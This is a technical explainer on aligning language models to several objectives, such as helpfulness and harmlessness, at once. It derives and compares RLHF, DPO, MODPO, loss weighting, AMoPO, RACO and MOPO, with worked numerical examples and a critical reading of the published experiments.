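# Aligning language models to several objectives without separate reward models

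## Training a language model on several preferences at once

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgments about the quality of its answers, after it has learned to predict text and follow instructions. The model produces two responses to a prompt, a person or another model picks the better one, and training makes responses like it more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, first trains a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a numerical score, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best known, train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a reward model.

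"Better" can mean more helpful, less harmful, more factual or more concise, and each such quality is an objective. Objectives often favor different responses in the same pair. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) use the prompt "How to become a serial killer". Response A, which refuses and mentions the legal risks, is less harmful, while response B, which gives a full and well-organized answer, is more helpful. An annotator who may give only one label has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and the label doesn't record that decision. A second annotator who agrees on both qualities but weighs them differently may choose the other response, and the disagreement then looks like noise in the dataset.

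Dai and colleagues found that annotators who judged the two objectives separately agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65% for a single overall label. This gain is modest and may not be general. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a dataset from the same group with 361,903 response pairs ranked separately on each objective, reported agreement of only 62.39% and 60.91%. The difference after training was larger. Ji and colleagues trained one model on separate labels and another on a mixed label, and asked GPT-4 to compare each with the model they had started from. The model trained on separate labels won 85.57% of comparisons on helpfulness and 82.57% on harmlessness, while the other won 65.07% and 68.64%. Part of that gap probably has other causes, since the run with separate labels also used safe/unsafe labels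 and adjusted the weight on harm during training.

### From comparisons to a score

A preference pair records which of two responses won, but not by how much. To turn such records into scores, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

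P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to 0.95. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. DPO depends on this property.

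To build a reward model, developers take a copy of the language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then train it to make the recorded choices probable. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

averaged over the dataset. It is large where the reward model ranks a pair the wrong way round and close to zero where it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

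The second stage trains the language model itself, which in this setting has the name policy: a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. The policy should earn a high score while staying near the reference model π₀, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training. The objective is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge, and the constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses close to the kinds on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Because a response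 is a string of discrete tokens, developers cannot differentiate this objective directly, so they use reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts probability toward those that scored well.

### One reward model for each objective

Multi-objective RLHF, or MORLHF, extends this pipeline. As Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, set it out, annotators first supply a separate dataset for each of n objectives, and developers fit a reward model to each, r₁ to rₙ. They then choose a weight vector w, whose entries sum to one, and run reinforcement learning on the weighted sum:

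expected (w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Suppose that in the serial-killer example the helpfulness model scores the refusal A at 0 and the full answer B at 2, while the harmlessness model scores A at 3 and B at −1. (These numbers are invented.) With equal weights of 0.5, A totals 1.5 and B totals 0.5, so training favours the refusal. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, A totals 0.6 and B totals 1.4, so training favours the answer. Training favours the answer whenever the helpfulness weight is above two thirds, so whoever sets the weight has to make explicitly a trade-off that a single label hides.

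Different users may want different weights, so the last step is to repeat the reinforcement learning for many weight vectors and keep all the resulting models. The aim is to trace the Pareto front, the set of models that cannot be improved on one objective without loss on another. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) explains why a model that maximizes the weighted sum is on this front if all the weights are positive. If another model did better on one objective and no worse on the rest, it would have a higher sum, so the first model could not have had the highest sum. The argument fails if a weight is zero, because the model may then have room to improve on that objective without loss on the others.

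*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that every point on the Pareto front corresponds to some weight vector if each objective carries the KL penalty, training finds the exact optimum, and some regularity conditions hold. It also shows that evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced models, because the same change in weights can move the model a long way along some parts of the front and hardly at all along others.

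Each weight vector needs its own training run and its own copy of the model, so experiments have used coarse grids. Zhou and colleagues used six weightings for helpfulness against harmlessness and four for a question-answering task. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. The two lowest and the three highest improved one objective but worsened the other. Even the middle weights, 1 and 2, improved the model less than the group's own method, which adjusts the weight during training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, reduced the number of runs to one per objective by averaging the parameters of the specialised models, and Lee and colleagues train a single policy that takes the weights in its prompt. Both methods still need a source of reward for every objective.

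Using a weighted sum also assumes that people always consider a large enough gain in helpfulness to make up for a given harm. Zhou and colleagues list this assumption among the limitations of their work. Dai and colleagues used an adjustable weight instead of a fixed one. Their method maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm, and raises or lowers the weight on harm during training to maintain that limit.

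MORLHF with PPO keeps at least four kinds of model in memory. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) and *RPEG* (2026) describe the same set for a single objective. Each further objective adds a reward model.

| Model | What it does | Updated during reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the original probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward models, one per objective | Score each finished response | No |
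| Critic | Estimates how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a good result from an ordinary one | Yes |

With two objectives, that makes five networks: the policy, the reference model, the critic and two reward models. *GDPO* (2026), a paper from NVIDIA, describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the default in recent work with several rewards. GRPO has the policy write a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response with the rest of its group. *CorrGRPO* (2026) notes that this avoids the need for a separate value model, another name for the critic. The standard version of GRPO, as *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) sets it out, still adds up the weighted rewards before comparing responses within the group. The KL penalty is optional in this version, and a run without it doesn't need the reference model either. Objectives that rest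 on human judgment usually still need a reward model to supply the scores.

### Direct Preference Optimization

DPO removes both the reward model and reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived it in three steps from the objective above, for a single reward r.

The first is to write down the best possible policy. For any reward r, the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence is

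π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula reweights the reference model's probabilities in favor of high-reward responses, more strongly when β is small. Z(x) is the sum of the reweighted values over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Call the resulting policy π′. For any policy π, the objective on a given prompt equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π′). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π′ and negative otherwise, so π′ is the optimum. The formula is of little direct use because summing over every possible response to compute Z(x) is infeasible.

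Next, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

One can reverse the first step and recover the reward that an optimal policy maximises from that policy and its reference model, except for a term that depends only on the prompt.

The third step removes that term. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. With the invented scores, the totals under equal weights are 1.5 for the refusal and 0.5 for the answer. If β is 0.5 and these are the only two possible responses, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model, the optimal policy refuses with probability 0.881 and answers with probability 0.119. The quantity β log(π / π₀) is then 0.283 for the refusal and −0.717 for the answer. Both values are lower than the original scores by 1.217, which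 is β log Z(x), so the difference between them is still exactly 1.

What remains is a formula for the probability of a human choice that contains only the policy and the reference model. Putting it into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) )

Training is now a classification problem on a fixed set of preference pairs. The policy generates no text during training, and only the policy π and the reference model π₀ are in memory. The score β log(π / π₀) replaces the reward model's output, so it is called the implicit reward.

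Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarisation. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose that updates then double the probability of the preferred response and halve that of the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards become 0.1 × log 2 = 0.069 and 0.1 × log 0.5 = −0.069, a gap of 0.139. The predicted probability of the annotator's choice rises from 0.5 to 0.535, and the loss falls to 0.626. With β at 0.5, the same change in the policy gives a probability of 0.667 and a loss of 0.405.

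With a lower β, the policy must therefore move further from the reference model to reach the same loss. For the predicted probability that the preferred response wins to reach 0.9, the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one must rise 81-fold over the reference model's when β is 0.5, and about 3.5 billion-fold when it is 0.1. The second figure is less extreme than it looks, because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens, often several hundred of them. Each pair's update is also weighted in proportion to the probability that the policy's implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

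An obvious way to extend DPO from one objective to several is to write a separate DPO loss for each objective's labels and train one policy on the weighted sum of the losses. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from this approach. On the serial-killer pair, the helpfulness loss raises the probability of B relative to A, while the harmlessness loss lowers it. This approach weights the losses, whereas MORLHF weights the scores, and no separate model estimates how much more helpful or more dangerous B is. Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), by Zhou and colleagues, learns one objective directly but still uses reward models for the others.

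## How much reward modelling each multi-objective method removes

Direct methods, which researchers often call "reward-free", drop reinforcement learning but do not always drop the model that scores responses. Some methods, such as MODPO, keep learned scorers in the loss, where the scorers' errors pass directly into the policy. A scorer can also label the better response in each pair, and the policy then learns the scorer's judgments from those labels. Several newer methods train on preference pairs alone, though a model labelled some of those pairs. A scorer that only evaluates finished models changes none of their parameters, but it can overrate a policy trained on that scorer's labels.

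### How MODPO combines pairs with reward models

Let k be the objective that MODPO learns from preference pairs, so that reward models supply the other n − 1. Zhou and colleagues derive the loss by repeating the DPO derivation with the weighted sum of rewards in place of a single reward. For the policy π that is optimal under a weight vector w,

w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

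As in DPO, Z(x) has to cancel, and the pairs for objective k make this possible. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ on that objective is

σ(rₖ(x, y₁) − rₖ(x, y₂))

The weighted sum in the first equation contains the term wₖrₖ. Moving every other reward to the right-hand side and dividing by wₖ gives

rₖ(x, y) = (1/wₖ) × [β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x) − Σ wᵢrᵢ(x, y)]

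where the sum runs over the objectives other than k. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels β log Z(x). The true rewards rᵢ remain, and since nobody knows them, Zhou and colleagues substitute trained reward models. The loss for a pair with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻ is then

−log σ( (1/wₖ) × [β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) − M] )

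with M = Σ wᵢ(rᵢ(x, y⁺) − rᵢ(x, y⁻)), again over the objectives other than k. M is the margin reward: the weighted amount by which the preferred response beats the rejected one on everything except objective k. If wₖ is 1, all other weights are 0, M vanishes and the DPO loss is left. As wₖ approaches 0, the factor 1/wₖ grows without limit, so the loss cannot train a policy that ignores objective k altogether. In code, the change from DPO takes two extra lines.

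The serial-killer prompt shows how the margin M affects training. In the invented scores from before, the refusal gets 0 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, while the full answer gets 2 and −1. The weights are equal, β is 0.5, and MODPO learns helpfulness from pairs. Because the helpfulness gap is 2, annotators who judge only helpfulness choose the full answer 88.1% of the time. For a pair in which the answer won, M is 0.5 × (−1 − 3) = −2. Both log-ratios are 0 at the start of training, so the quantity inside σ is 2 × (0 + 2) = 4, which gives the answer a predicted win rate of 98.2%. This is higher than 88.1%, so training lowers the answer's probability until the quantity inside σ falls to 2. That happens when the refusal's implicit reward is 1 higher than the answer's, because 2 × (−1 + 2) = 2.

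A gap of 1 in favour of the refusal matches the weighted sum of scores and corresponds to the policy that refuses with probability 0.881. This probability matches the annotators' 88.1% only by coincidence. MODPO makes the full answer less likely, even though annotators mostly preferred it in the helpfulness pairs, because the harmlessness scores already predict a larger helpfulness lead than the labels support. Plain DPO on the same pairs would have made the full answer more likely.

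In the same example, suppose a poor harmlessness model put the gap between the two responses at 2 instead of 4. M would then be −1, and training would wrongly settle where the two responses are equally likely. MORLHF would make the same error because the weighted scores would tie. MODPO is guaranteed to reach the same optimum as MORLHF, so errors in the reward models affect both methods. However, MODPO's margin models score only responses already in the dataset, whereas MORLHF's reward models score whatever the policy writes during training.

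Zhou and colleagues also cover the case where no objective has preference pairs. They label pairs of responses at random and let every reward model contribute to the margin. No model can predict random labels better than 50:50, so the loss is lowest when the quantity inside σ is 0, which makes the implicit reward gap equal to the gap in weighted scores. The policy therefore learns only from the reward models, still without reinforcement learning. They used this version to train on relevance, factuality and completeness together.

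### Where the margin rewards came from

For their safety experiment, Zhou and colleagues took 10,000 examples from BeaverTails. They first trained a harmless model with DPO on the harmlessness pairs. They then used its implicit reward, β log(π_harmless / π₀), as the harmlessness score in the margin while training further policies on the helpfulness pairs. A second trained language model thus replaces the network with a single-number output. The harmless model also serves as the policy for a helpfulness weight of 0, where the factor 1/wₖ is undefined.

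The form of the margin model seems to matter little. Zhou and colleagues compared three designs, varying which dataset supplied the margin and whether the margin model was a DPO-trained policy or an explicit reward model built on the reference model's embeddings. All three performed similarly, and none was consistently better.

The same experiment also used models to label data and grade policies. In one version, two published reward models, which the BeaverTails group had trained on its full dataset, relabelled the 10,000 examples and then graded the finished policies. Because the labels and grades follow the same standard, this version cleanly tests how well each method optimises a known reward, but it doesn't measure how well the policies please people. In a second version, human annotators supplied the labels, GPT-4 judged harmlessness, and GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness.

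For question answering, Zhou and colleagues skipped the first stage and downloaded their margin models from an earlier project on fine-grained feedback. That project had trained the reward models on annotators' marks of irrelevant, incorrect and incomplete passages in answers. The relevance and factuality models give +1 for each part of a sentence without an error and −1 for each part with one, and the completeness model gives a continuous score. The policy learned overall quality from human preference pairs. Zhou and colleagues also used the downloaded models in their evaluation, so part of the measured improvement is in the scores that had shaped the policy. When overall quality had a low weight, some policies copied passages from the source text, which avoids factual errors and omissions but doesn't produce much of an answer.

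MODPO can use one set of margin models for every weight vector, because the weights in its loss multiply the models' outputs and do not enter their training. Zhou and colleagues state this and confirmed it in a question-answering experiment that reused the same public models at every weighting. Chen and colleagues are therefore wrong that MODPO requires "training separate reward models for different weight configurations". The confusion may arise because MODPO does need a new policy for each weight vector, and Zhou and colleagues describe each policy as an implicit "collective reward model". Chen and colleagues also list MODPO among methods that do not let users specify weights, although the weight vector w appears in the loss.

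### Weighting losses instead of scores

With two objectives and a helpfulness weight w, loss weighting minimises

(1 − w) × DPO loss on the harmlessness pairs + w × DPO loss on the helpfulness pairs

Weighting the losses produces a different policy from MORLHF's weighted sum of rewards, even with the same weights, although the two methods look similar. If both objectives have labels for the same two responses and the policy is flexible enough to fit them, the loss is lowest when the predicted chance of one response winning equals the weighted average of its chances on each objective. In the example, the full answer wins 88.1% of helpfulness comparisons and 1.8% of harmlessness comparisons. With equal weights the average is 44.9%, which gives an implicit reward gap of 0.20 in favour of the refusal, compared with a gap of 1 under MORLHF and MODPO. With β at 0.5, the loss-weighted policy therefore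 refuses with probability 0.60, compared with 0.88 under the other two methods. It starts to favour the answer at a helpfulness weight of 0.56, compared with 0.67 for the others.

The difference grows when one response is extremely bad. If the harmlessness gap were 40 instead of 4, the answer's share of wins in the harmlessness comparisons would fall from 1.8% to almost zero. The average would fall only from 44.9% to 44.0%, so the policy would hardly change. In the weighted sum of scores, the refusal's lead would rise from 1 to 19. Averaged choice probabilities therefore contain little information about how much worse a clearly worse response is. A reward model can provide that information to the extent that it has learned it.

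In the version of their safety experiment where reward models supplied the labels, Zhou and colleagues found that MODPO gave better trade-offs than loss weighting at both values of β they tried. They suggest that learning two objectives at once from separate noisy datasets may hinder training, whereas MODPO learns them in stages. The averaging in loss weighting may also contribute, because a policy can match average choice probabilities without maximising any weighted sum of scores, and so can fall short of the Pareto front measured by the reward models.

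A simpler way to avoid contradictory labels is to keep only the pairs on which all objectives agree. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, tested this on a toy problem with a known Pareto front, and the resulting policies missed large parts of that front. This filtering discards the pairs that require a trade-off, which can be the majority.

DPO soups apply the parameter averaging of Rame and colleagues to policies trained with DPO, one for each objective:

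θ = (1 − w) × θ_harmless + w × θ_helpful

Two training runs are enough for any number of weightings between two objectives, and no reward model takes part. But a language model's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so nothing guarantees that the averaged model is the one that training at those weights would have produced. MODPO also outperformed DPO soups in the safety experiment. (Developers can instead mix the predictions of the specialised models while they generate text.)

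Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, go further and remove the reference model as well. Their method, Adaptive Multi-objective Preference Optimization, replaces the implicit reward β log(π / π₀) with β times the average log-probability per token, a substitution they take from an earlier method called SimPO. For each of K dimensions, such as helpfulness or correctness, a template adds to the prompt a description of the dimension and a score. Writing xₖ for the prompt with the template for dimension k, the loss on a pair is

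−Σ αₖ log σ( (β / |y⁺|) log π(y⁺|xₖ) − (β / |y⁻|) log π(y⁻|xₖ) )

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. The same response wins in every term of this loss, and only the prompt differs. AMoPO as published therefore does not train on labels that contradict one another, as loss weighting on separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels does.

To set the weights αₖ, AMoPO computes the mean and variance of the probabilities that the policy assigns to the response tokens for each dimension, and draws a number from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. It then converts the numbers for all dimensions into positive weights that sum to one. Dimensions on which the model is more confident tend to receive more weight, but the effect is mild because token probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and the conversion uses the exponential function. For example, draws of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 would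 become weights of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27.

Liu and colleagues compared these adaptive weights with equal fixed ones, using GPT-4o as judge. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the adaptive weights raised the win rate by 0.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lowered it by 0.8 on Arena-Hard. The gains on the two benchmarks were 0.3 and 0.6 points for the 14-billion-parameter model, and 4.0 and 3.6 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Weights based on the model's confidence do not help a user who wants a particular balance, but Liu and colleagues note that developers can set the weights by any other rule.

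AMoPO needs no reward model in its loss, but GPT-4o supplied some of its training labels. The training set, HelpSteer2, already had scores for helpfulness and correctness, and GPT-4o added scores for instruction following. GPT-4o also judged the models' answers on the benchmarks. On the 14-billion-parameter model, AMoPO won 63.9% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, against 55.7% for MODPO and 58.6% for the single-objective method SimPO. Since SimPO also did better than MODPO, much of AMoPO's lead over MODPO may come from its per-token reward rather than its handling of several objectives. These benchmarks measure overall quality, so they give little evidence about how well a method trades one objective against another.

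### How RACO handles conflicting gradients

Loss weighting also handles conflicting gradients poorly, a problem Chen and colleagues set out to correct. The gradient of an objective's loss is the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest, and training steps in the opposite direction. When two objectives' gradients conflict, a step opposite their weighted sum can improve the heavily weighted objective and worsen the other, even where another step would have improved both.

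The older multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for steps that make no objective worse. Chen and colleagues consider it too conservative and too computationally demanding for large models, and it may stop at a compromise unrelated to the user's weights for the objectives. They build instead on conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a 2021 method for training one network on several tasks. Their method, Reward-free Alignment for Conflicted Objectives (RACO), adds a limit on how far CAGrad may depart from the user's weights.

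Chen and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts on which two objectives disagree completely. The user gives the first objective a weight of 0.05 and the second 0.95. RACO begins by computing a DPO loss and its gradient for each objective. In the example these are g₁ = (1, −1.76) and g₂ = (−1, 0.24). The weighted sum is

g₀ = 0.05 × g₁ + 0.95 × g₂ = (−0.9, 0.14)

and loss weighting would simply step against g₀. CAGrad searches the neighbourhood of g₀, within a distance of c times its length, for the update that most helps whichever objective benefits least. The constant c lies between 0 and 1. The solution has the form

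g₀ + c‖g₀‖ × G / ‖G‖, with G = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and p₁ and p₂ are non-negative and sum to one. With two objectives, finding them requires only the solution of a quadratic equation, however many parameters the model has.

In the example, p is (0.69, 0.31), so CAGrad puts 69% of the correction on an objective the user weighted at 5%. The correction vector, (0.39, −1.15), points partly against the weighted gradient, with a cosine of −0.46 between them. RACO prevents this by replacing each pᵢ with the smaller of pᵢ and the user's weight wᵢ. The coefficients become (0.05, 0.31) and the correction becomes (−0.26, −0.02), which has a cosine of 0.98 with the weighted gradient. The coefficients no longer sum to one, but this doesn't matter because the formula resets the correction's length and uses only its direction. Setting c to 0 reduces RACO to loss weighting.

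After one step in this example, the weighted loss has fallen from 0.46 to 0.39 with RACO, 0.42 with loss weighting and 0.44 with CAGrad. Much of RACO's early lead comes from taking a longer step in nearly the same direction. After 100 steps, loss weighting has the lowest weighted loss, at 0.20, compared with 0.22 for RACO and 0.27 for CAGrad. By then, the loss on the minor objective has risen from 1.41 to 2.19 with RACO and to 2.87 with loss weighting.

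Chen and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for the clipped update. Write L for the weighted sum of the DPO losses. Suppose that the gradient of each loss changes smoothly, with a limit on how fast it can vary, and that the step size η is small enough in relation to that limit. Then after T steps, the smallest squared length of the gradient of L reached so far is at most

2L(θ₀) / (η(1 − c²)T)

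where θ₀ stands for the starting parameters. The gradient therefore shrinks to zero, and any point on which training settles is a critical point of the weighted loss. It is also Pareto-critical, meaning that no small change in the parameters would, to first order, reduce all the losses at once. The argument for this is short. If some direction reduced every loss, it would also reduce their weighted sum, and the gradient of the sum could not be zero.

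The theorem shows that the correction does not lead training away from the user's weights, but it does not show that RACO outperforms loss weighting. Gradient descent on the weighted loss also reaches its critical points, and the bound is tightest when c is 0. At c = 0.8, the largest value that Chen and colleagues use, the bound is 2.8 times looser. A second theorem shows that, with two objectives, CAGrad with clipping guarantees at least as much progress per step on the weighted loss as CAGrad without it, but does not compare either with loss weighting. If RACO finds better models in practice, it must be because a neural network's loss has many critical points or because training stops before it reaches one.

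RACO's training converges to critical points of the weighted DPO loss, so its weights mean the same thing as in loss weighting. They average choice probabilities, so a disastrous response counts little more than a clearly worse one. Chen and colleagues list other limits: a Pareto-critical point need not be on the Pareto front, their proof assumes exact gradients although training uses small random batches, and they don't estimate how many preference pairs a developer needs.

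#### What the RACO experiments found

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on summaries of Reddit posts, and Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B on BeaverTails. They compared RACO against loss weighting and AMoPO at five weightings from 0.2 to 0.8. Their version of AMoPO takes weights from the user, so it apparently differs from the one Liu and colleagues describe.

The first summary task had two objectives, quality and conciseness. Human annotators had chosen the winner on quality, and the shorter of the two summaries won on conciseness. In 60% of the 92,858 pairs, the objectives conflicted fully because the better summary was also the longer one. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly each policy favoured the winning response in 2,000 held-out pairs. When the objectives had unequal weights, loss weighting and AMoPO generally improved the more heavily weighted one and worsened the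 other, while RACO improved both.

The measure averages σ(log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)) over the pairs. On a fully conflicting pair, the values for quality and conciseness always add up to 1, so any gain on one is an equal loss on the other. RACO can therefore only have improved both by learning more from pairs on which the objectives agree. That is still useful, but RACO did not find summaries that resolve the conflict in the other 60%. The measure also depends only on the probabilities of existing summaries, so it does not test what the policies write.

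For the second summary task, which weighed quality against faithfulness to the original post, Chen and colleagues did test generated text. Two small published models scored summaries of 2,000 posts, and RACO gave the best trade-offs on both Qwen and Llama, especially at unequal weights. They do not state who or what labelled the training pairs for faithfulness. If a model labelled them, training in this experiment depended indirectly on a learned scorer.

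In the BeaverTails evaluation, reward models published by the BeaverTails group graded the responses. GPT-5.1 also compared RACO's responses with those of each baseline, under instructions to put harmlessness first. RACO's win rates in these comparisons ranged from 43.4% to 78.9%. They were all above 50% for the instruction-tuned Qwen model and the Gemma base model. For the Qwen base model and the instruction-tuned Gemma model, six of the twelve were below 50%, all at helpfulness weights of 0.2 or 0.5. Chen and colleagues explain that at these weights RACO gave up a little harmlessness for a larger gain in helpfulness, which a judge told to put harmlessness first does not reward.

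The percentages match fractions of 166, so each is probably based on 166 judgments. With that many judgments, chance alone could produce any rate between about 42% and 58%, and roughly half of the reported rates fall in this range. The evidence for RACO is stronger at a helpfulness weight of 0.8, where every rate was above 50% and the highest was 76.5%. In one example from that setting, a user plans to break the brakes on someone's bicycle. The Gemma base model trained with AMoPO replied that this "sounds like a great plan". The loss-weighted model advised talking to an adult, and the RACO model told the user not to do it because it is illegal.

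Clipping made the most difference at extreme weights and little at balanced ones, where it applies less often. RACO also has an extra setting, c, which Chen and colleagues tuned for each kind of model, choosing 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma model and 0.8 for the base models. Loss weighting has no equivalent setting, so this tuning may have given RACO some advantage.

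### Limits on objectives, and one policy for all weights

Agnihotri and colleagues question whether users can choose weights at all, and ask what a setting such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply. Their method, MOPO, maximises one primary objective and sets a minimum for each of the others. It works with win rates instead of Bradley-Terry scores. If μ is the model that produced the responses in the dataset, MOPO looks for the policy that maximises

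win rate against μ on the primary objective − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

while its win rate on every secondary objective k stays at or above a threshold bₖ. The constant τ plays the part of β.

To solve this, MOPO gives each secondary objective a multiplier λₖ, which rises while the policy is below the threshold and falls when there is room to spare. For fixed multipliers, the best policy reweights the reference model as in DPO's derivation:

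π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp( (p(y) + Σ λₖqₖ(y)) / τ )

where p(y) and qₖ(y) are the chances that response y beats one from μ on the primary objective and on objective k. Weights have returned in the form of λ, but the algorithm finds them and the user sets limits instead. Since p and q are probabilities, MOPO shares the blind spot of loss weighting for the size of a difference. The last step is a form of supervised learning. The policy learns to reproduce responses from the dataset, and each counts in proportion to how much more likely the formula makes it than the reference model did.

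A win rate estimated from limited data may be too high, and a policy could then appear to meet a threshold that it misses in use. MOPO therefore applies the threshold to a pessimistic estimate. For each secondary objective, it uses the lowest estimated win rate across distributions of responses near the reference model. In practice, the algorithm replaces the reference model at regular intervals with a recent version of the policy and resets each threshold to a fraction of what that version achieved. This guards against sudden losses on a secondary objective, but it does not guarantee that harm will stay below a level the user chose in advance.

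MOPO's loss contains no reward model, but Agnihotri and colleagues used published reward models in their language-model experiments to grade helpfulness, harmlessness, humour and several qualities of summaries. One of their baselines is DPO trained on pairs in which both reward models prefer the same response, so reward models labelled at least those data and may also have labelled MOPO's training pairs. In a test with three objectives, MOPO's policy averaged 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness on normalised scales. PARM, which trains a single reward model for all objectives, scored lower on helpfulness (0.31) and humour (0.17) but higher on harmlessness (0.23). MODPO scored 0.04, −0.09 and 0.08, respectively.

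MODPO, loss weighting and RACO need a new training run for each new balance of objectives. COS-DPO, which Ren, Xiao and colleagues published in 2025, extends DPO by giving the policy the objective weights as an input. Chen and colleagues place it among methods that train a single steerable policy, which the user can adjust by changing the weights instead of training again. Like loss weighting, COS-DPO learns from pairs with a separate label for each objective.

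### Where each method still uses a scorer

The table lists methods by how heavily they use reward models during training, from most to least. Some methods have several rows or entries because their experiments used scorers in different ways.

| Method and experiment | Scorer in the loss or reward | Scorer in labelling | Scorer in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | A reward model for every objective, applied to newly written responses | None needed | Varies between experiments |
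| MODPO with random labels | A reward model for every objective, applied to existing pairs | None; the labels carry no information | Published reward models |
| MODPO, question answering with human preferences | Published reward models for all objectives but one | None | Some of the same reward models |
| MODPO, safety | Implicit reward of a DPO-trained harmless model | None with human labels; two reward models in the controlled version | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or the two labelling models |
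| AMoPO | None | GPT-4o for instruction following | GPT-4o |
| MOPO | None | Reward models for at least one baseline | Published reward models |
| Loss weighting and DPO soups, in Zhou and colleagues' comparison | None | Two reward models | The same two reward models |
| RACO and loss weighting, faithfulness | None | Not stated | Two published models |
| RACO and loss weighting, safety | None | None | Published reward models and GPT-5.1 |
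| RACO and loss weighting, conciseness | None | None; people judged quality and a length rule decided conciseness | None; held-out pairs |

Only the conciseness experiment uses no separate learned scorer at any stage, and in that experiment a word count could serve as a proxy for one of the two objectives.

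## The reward implied by a directly trained model

A method that trains a policy without a learned reward model still produces an implicit one. Any policy π, even a randomly altered one, is optimal for its own implicit reward, β log(π / π₀), so this optimality alone is little evidence of quality. DPO goes further by searching for the policy whose implicit reward best fits the preference pairs, using the same criterion that developers use to fit an explicit reward model.

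### Why implicit rewards cannot compare prompts

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt:

r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x)

Equivalent rewards, which differ only by a term f(x) that depends on the prompt, predict the same preferences because f(x) cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. They also lead to the same optimal policy, because adding f(x) multiplies the unnormalized probability of every response to a prompt by the same factor, and dividing by Z(x) removes that factor. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every class of equivalent rewards has a member of the form β log(π / π₀). For this member, the sum of π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses equals one. A reward written in this form can therefore represent any set of Bradley-Terry preferences, and it loses only the part of the score that all responses to a prompt share.

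The implicit reward omits the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, which matters when comparing prompts. In the earlier example, scores of 1.5 and 0.5 became implicit rewards of 0.283 and −0.717, and scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would have given the same result. An implicit reward above zero means that training made the response more likely than it was under the reference model, not that the response is good. When β is 0.5, an excellent answer that the reference model already gives with probability 0.9 can have an implicit reward of at most about 0.05, while a mediocre answer that started at a probability of 0.001 can reach 3.45. A developer can use the implicit reward to rank several answers to one prompt, but not to find the prompts that a model handles badly or to set one pass mark for all prompts.

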